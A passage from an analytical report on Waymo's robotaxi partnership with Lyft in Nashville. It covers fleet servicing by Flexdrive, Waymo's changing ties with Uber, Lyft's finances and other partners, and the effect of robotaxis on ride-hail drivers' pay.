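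Some of the additional cars may be Ojais, purpose-built Waymo vehicles made by the Chinese company Zeekr. Alvarez expects them to reach Nashville eventually. The Ojai uses the sixth-generation Waymo Driver, with 13 cameras instead of the Jaguar's 29. Observers had counted more than 950 Ojais at Waymo's factory site in Mesa, Arizona, by mid-August. If they come to Nashville, Flexdrive will have to train its technicians on a second vehicle while it is still learning to maintain the Jaguars.

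## What the partnership does for Waymo, Lyft and drivers

In Nashville, Lyft gives Waymo a company to look after its cars and a second app to help fill them. Waymo opened the service without fully relying on either. In its August remarks on second-quarter results, Lyft (2026) said it "took over" fleet operations in June, about two months after the first public rides. Its app began offering Waymo rides in September. Flexdrive was already hiring in April and may have helped before the handover. Waymo evidently had another way to keep a couple of dozen cars running that spring, but Lyft's help matters more with a fleet of hundreds.

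### How Nashville compares with Waymo's other arrangements

| Arrangement | How people book | Who services the cars | Main drawback for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own app and own depot | Waymo | Waymo | It must build the depot and find every passenger |
| Own app and a fleet contractor | Waymo | A company such as Avis or Moove | It must still find every passenger |
| Uber in Austin and Atlanta | Uber only, until January 2028 | Uber, at least for cleaning | The passengers are Uber's customers |
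| Lyft in Nashville | Waymo or Lyft | Flexdrive | It relies on one company for both the depot and the second app |

Waymo can replace a fleet contractor without losing customers, because passengers book through Waymo and may never know who cleans the car. It also has several contractors to choose from. In September 2026, Tamburin and Muller listed Avomo, Avis and Moove among its fleet partners. Fortune had said Waymo avoided getting too close to any one company.

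Uber gave Waymo access to many customers from the first day in Austin and Atlanta, but Waymo had no app of its own there. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the experience on Uber a "crapshoot" because riders can't be sure of getting a Waymo, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Riders can't be sure of getting one through Lyft's app either, but in Nashville they can use Waymo's app instead.

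### What Waymo and Uber have decided

Waymo's cars left Uber's app in Phoenix in 2026. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) reported the end of the pilot on 29 June. The Financial Times dated it to May, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026). Phoenix is the closest precedent for Nashville because riders there could also book through either Waymo's app or a partner's. The precedent is discouraging for Lyft, but the pilot involved just over a dozen cars, so it is weak evidence of how Waymo would treat a partner that helps fill hundreds.

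Reports about Austin and Atlanta conflict mainly because they mix up two dates:

- **January 2028** is when Waymo will launch its own app in both cities and Uber's exclusivity will end. Waymo has given notice of this, and Uber confirmed it on 24 July 2026, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*.
- **May 2028** is when the current contract expires. Waymo says it will keep its cars on Uber's app until then.

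Exclusivity will therefore end, but Waymo and Uber may not break completely. In *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*, Huang (2026) wrote in August that Waymo was considering leaving the partnership, which fairly describes the choice it faces for May 2028. But Huang also placed the end of exclusivity in May, four months too late. Slashdot's headline announces a break that has not happened. According to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*, Uber still planned in November to list Waymo's rides for as long as the agreement lasts.

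From January to May 2028, Austin and Atlanta should have much the same booking arrangement as Nashville, with Waymo's cars available through both its own app and a partner's. Uber will also be able to bring other self-driving companies onto its app in those cities. Uber's shares fell by more than 4% on the day it confirmed the notice.

Waymo and Uber had also quarreled over the quality of the service. Waymo complained about Uber's routing and the cleanliness of the cars, while Uber said it was limited in how it could deploy them, according to IT之家. Some Waymos got lost together in Atlanta in May 2026, reportedly because of Uber's routing. Uber had written to Waymo about cars illegally passing school buses. Lyft could have similar disputes with Waymo, especially over cleaning, since a dirty car in Nashville annoys Waymo's customers as well as Lyft's.

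A dispute over regulation may be harder to settle. In New Jersey, Uber proposed a three-year pilot in which human drivers would provide at least 85% of the trips on any robotaxi platform. Waymo's own app has no human drivers, so under that rule Waymo would have to reach passengers through a company like Uber. Waymo favored high license fees for new operators of self-driving cars, which would make it harder for Uber to find other suppliers. Lyft would benefit from Uber's position on both points because it also has human drivers and wants several robotaxi companies to choose from.

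### What Lyft earns from Nashville

According to Tessier's account of Lyft's statements on 5 November, Lyft earns money from the service through rides on its own app and through fees tied to the availability of the cars that Flexdrive looks after. When the companies announced the deal, they left open how Lyft would earn back the cost of the depot, and these fees are part of the answer. If the fee works as Tessier describes, Flexdrive gets paid for keeping a Jaguar clean, charged and available, even if few people want a ride that day. Waymo would then bear the cost of weak demand, though Lyft would lose money whenever a car was stuck in the workshop.

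With a fee like this, whether Flexdrive covers its costs depends heavily on the size of the fleet. As an invented example, suppose Waymo pays $50 a day for each available car, and Flexdrive's 70 employees cost $60,000 each a year. A fleet of 50 cars would bring in about $0.9 million a year against $4.2 million in staff costs. Flexdrive would need about 230 cars to cover its staff, and more to cover the building, electricity and parts. Lyft therefore has a strong reason to want the promised hundreds of cars quickly. Its chief financial officer, Michael Brous, said the Nashville fleet would grow significantly by the end of 2026.

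Even 300 cars would bring in only about $5.5 million a year at that rate, less than a tenth of 1% of Lyft's revenue. The deal can matter to Lyft's finances only if Lyft repeats the arrangement elsewhere, as it plans to. Jeremy Bird told Tamburin and Muller that Lyft wanted to show the model works in Nashville before expanding it.

Lyft's third-quarter results came too early to test the partnership model. The quarter ended on 30 September, three weeks after Waymos appeared on Lyft's app and about two weeks before the permanent depot was due to open. Gross bookings, roughly the total customers pay, rose 17% to $5.6 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lyft Q3 2026* (2026). Lyft still lost $9.7 million, after $117.9 million in charges for legal, tax and regulatory matters.

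The charges also reduced revenue by $69.1 million. Without them, revenue would have been about $1.89 billion, still slightly less than the $1.91 billion analysts expected, so they don't account for the whole shortfall, although 24/7 Wall St. said they did.

Lyft's shares fell 8% the next morning to $16.82, according to FinancialContent's *Why Lyft (LYFT) stock is nosediving* (2026). They had been worth about $20.20 just before the Nashville announcement in September 2025, so the gain that followed it had disappeared. The November fall came from charges unrelated to robotaxis, so it does not reflect on the Nashville service, but it shows that the partnership has done little to protect the shares from Lyft's other problems.

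Lyft also expects the cost per mile of running self-driving cars to fall by about 20% by 2030, and by up to 25% with Flexdrive's help, according to a machine-generated summary of its February earnings call (MarketBeat, 2026). If a mile costs $2 now, it would cost about $1.60 without Flexdrive and as little as $1.50 with it. The extra ten cents would add up across a large fleet, but Waymo owns the cars in Nashville and could claim much of the saving when the companies negotiate fees.

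### Lyft's other robotaxi partners

Waymo is one of several companies that Lyft has signed up:

- **May Mobility** began a pilot with Lyft in Atlanta in September 2025, using hybrid Toyota Siennas. A safety driver was on board, according to Transport Topics' *Lyft Delivers Strong Bookings Outlook, Easing Concerns*.
- **Baidu**, the Chinese technology company, is Lyft's partner for Europe. In August 2026 Lyft was testing Baidu's sixth-generation cars in London.
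- **Mobileye and Marubeni** are its partners for the planned service in Dallas.
- **Benteler**, an Austrian manufacturer, agreed to supply self-driving shuttles, which Lyft planned to introduce in 2026.
- **Tensor** plans to sell self-driving cars to private owners. Lyft calls them "Lyft-ready", meaning that owners could offer rides on its app.

Nashville was probably the first city where Lyft offered driverless rides. Lyft's Atlanta service with May Mobility began a year earlier, but it started with a safety driver. Atlanta would have been first only if May Mobility removed that driver before 9 September 2026. Lyft's earlier trial with Waymo in Phoenix also used safety drivers.

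Lyft's partnerships with other companies make it less dependent on Waymo, but none of those companies had a driverless service nearly as large as Waymo's. If Waymo left, Lyft could offer the Nashville depot to another company, although it might have to change the equipment and would need a partner ready to operate in the city.

### Whether Waymo can replace Lyft

Lyft argues that it will have a lasting role because every robotaxi needs charging, cleaning and repairs, whichever app its passengers use. In its third-quarter remarks in 2025, Lyft said the industry saw it as "a critical enabler" for self-driving cars. Tamburin and Muller made a more modest case, writing that Lyft may never match Uber's size but that its willingness to work behind the scenes could make it the kind of partner Waymo wants. Waymo's quarrels with Uber support this, because a fleet manager that doesn't insist on controlling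 the relationship with customers is less of a threat to Waymo.

The opposing view is that Waymo can replace Lyft in both of its roles, since it already has other fleet contractors and an app that works across the whole service area. Waymo carried passengers in Nashville for five months before Lyft's app offered Waymo rides, and it has loosened or ended its arrangements with Uber in three cities. Uber is also spending heavily on depots and charging stations for self-driving cars, and could compete with Flexdrive for work from other robotaxi companies.

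For Waymo, the depot looks harder to replace than Lyft's app. To leave Flexdrive, Waymo would need trained staff and another large site with enough electricity for hundreds of cars. If it stopped offering cars on Lyft's app, it could keep serving its own customers from the same depot. But it would lose demand from Lyft riders during the day, when many cars would otherwise stand idle. That demand becomes less valuable as Waymo's own app gets busier.

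Lyft's fleet work is therefore more likely to last than its role in booking rides, but it may not be very profitable. Avis, Moove and Avomo can bid for similar contracts in other cities, and that kind of competition usually keeps margins low. If Waymo hired Flexdrive in a second city, that would be good evidence that it values Flexdrive's work, especially if it chose Flexdrive over an existing contractor.

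### Lyft's claim that drivers and robotaxis will grow together

Lyft calls its plan a "hybrid" future, in which self-driving cars enlarge the market and human drivers still have plenty of work. Its best evidence is that its rides in the part of the San Francisco area where robotaxis operate rose by about 20% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

That is a real point against the simplest prediction, that robotaxis take rides from human drivers one for one. Waymo offers its cars in San Francisco through its own app, so Lyft's growth there came despite a large driverless competitor. But there are several reasons not to read too much into it:

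- Lyft chose its best example. It described San Francisco's growth as the strongest of all its markets with self-driving cars.
- Other changes also increased demand. Lyft credited California's insurance reform and the soccer World Cup with adding rides, and it had begun offering licensed taxis on its app in San Francisco.
- Lyft's companywide ride total includes trips on its shared bikes, which had a record quarter. It is unclear whether the San Francisco figure does too.
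- More rides do not necessarily mean more pay. If rides rise by 20% but the number of drivers rises by 30%, each driver gets about 8% fewer rides.

### What drivers in Atlanta report

Atlanta is a useful comparison for Nashville because Waymo has carried the public there since June 2025. In August 2026, the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union said its members had reported lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since then, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*. The union's Liza Ramsey asked members of the city council for an impact fee of 50 cents to $1 per robotaxi ride to fund job training, grants and other help for drivers who lose work. The union also wants limits on the number of robotaxis, more data from the companies and a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport, which is a reliable source of fares for human drivers.

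Ramsey acknowledged that the evidence is weak. The union has no combined data on its members' income, only anecdotes and screenshots of earnings shared in a WhatsApp group. Drivers unhappy with their pay are more likely to post there. Ramsey also said that higher gas, insurance and maintenance costs could have contributed.

The effect on drivers could be noticeable, judging by Waymo's mileage in Atlanta. Its driverless cars covered about 3.2 million miles there between April and June 2026. If each ride takes 5 miles, including the empty drive to the passenger, that is about 7,000 rides a day. If a full-time driver completes 15 rides a day, the cars were doing the work of roughly 470 drivers. Drivers lost less work than that, because some passengers would otherwise have taken their own cars, walked or stayed at home.

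Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says that human drivers on its app in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money". He also told Fast Company that Uber is recruiting fewer drivers there, partly to protect the earnings of its existing drivers. Both statements may be true, but they do not support the idea that the number of drivers grows along with the number of robotaxis. Average pay can rise because fewer people share the work, and the average does not include people Uber never recruited. Uber also has an interest in reassuring its drivers.

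Waymo has offered a $20 million fund for displaced drivers and argues that its growth will create new jobs supporting the cars. The union's proposed fee would raise about $1.3 million to $2.6 million a year at 7,000 rides a day. Unlike a fixed fund, it would raise more as robotaxi rides increased. Nashville might struggle to copy the fee because Tennessee bans local rules for driverless cars.

### Driving work and depot work in Nashville

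Working at Flexdrive's depot is one way for drivers to join the new business. Current or former Lyft drivers had taken half of the jobs filled by April. If that share held, they would fill about 35 of the first 70.

The number of jobs looks reasonable for the current fleet but small for the planned one. Seventy people working five days a week fill about 50 shifts a day. If each Waymo gives 30 rides a day, 50 cars give 1,500, which would take human drivers about 100 full-time shifts. Matching 300 cars would take about 600 shifts. Flexdrive would probably hire more people for a fleet of that size, but a robotaxi depot saves money only if it needs far fewer workers than it would take to drive the cars.

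The jobs also suit different people. A mechanic or an experienced driver who wants a steady wage may prefer the depot. Someone who drives for a few hours after another job, or while the children are at school, needs to choose when to work, which is hard to do on a depot shift that has to get cars ready by 7 a.m. Waymo's remote assistance jobs are even less of a substitute for driving, since the agents can work in other cities or countries.

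### How to separate robotaxis from other causes of lower pay

A useful study would need each driver's hourly earnings after expenses, counting the time spent waiting for a request. It would also need, for each neighborhood and hour, the number of drivers working, the number of ride requests and the fares. Weekly pay alone is misleading, because a driver can keep it steady by working more hours.

Researchers could then compare driver pay inside and outside the robotaxi service area. Suppose hourly pay in central Nashville falls from $20.00 to $17.50 after Waymo expands, while pay in Antioch and Madison, outside the area, falls from $18.00 to $17.00. Higher gas prices would affect drivers in all three places, so they could explain the $1.00 fall outside the area. The remaining $1.50 of the fall in central Nashville would be a first estimate of the effect of robotaxis.

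The estimate would be too low if drivers responded by leaving the center for Antioch and Madison, because the extra competition would reduce pay there too. Researchers would therefore also need to compare Nashville with a similar city without robotaxis. They should follow the same drivers over time, including those who quit, since average pay can rise just because the lowest earners leave.

Waymo's gradual rollout in Nashville would help with such a study. The service opened to the public in April, joined Lyft's app in September, and reached the airport and Green Hills in October, so researchers could check whether drivers' pay changed in each place soon after the cars arrived. They would need trip records from both Lyft and Uber, because many drivers use both apps and a fall in earnings on one may only mean they switched to the other.
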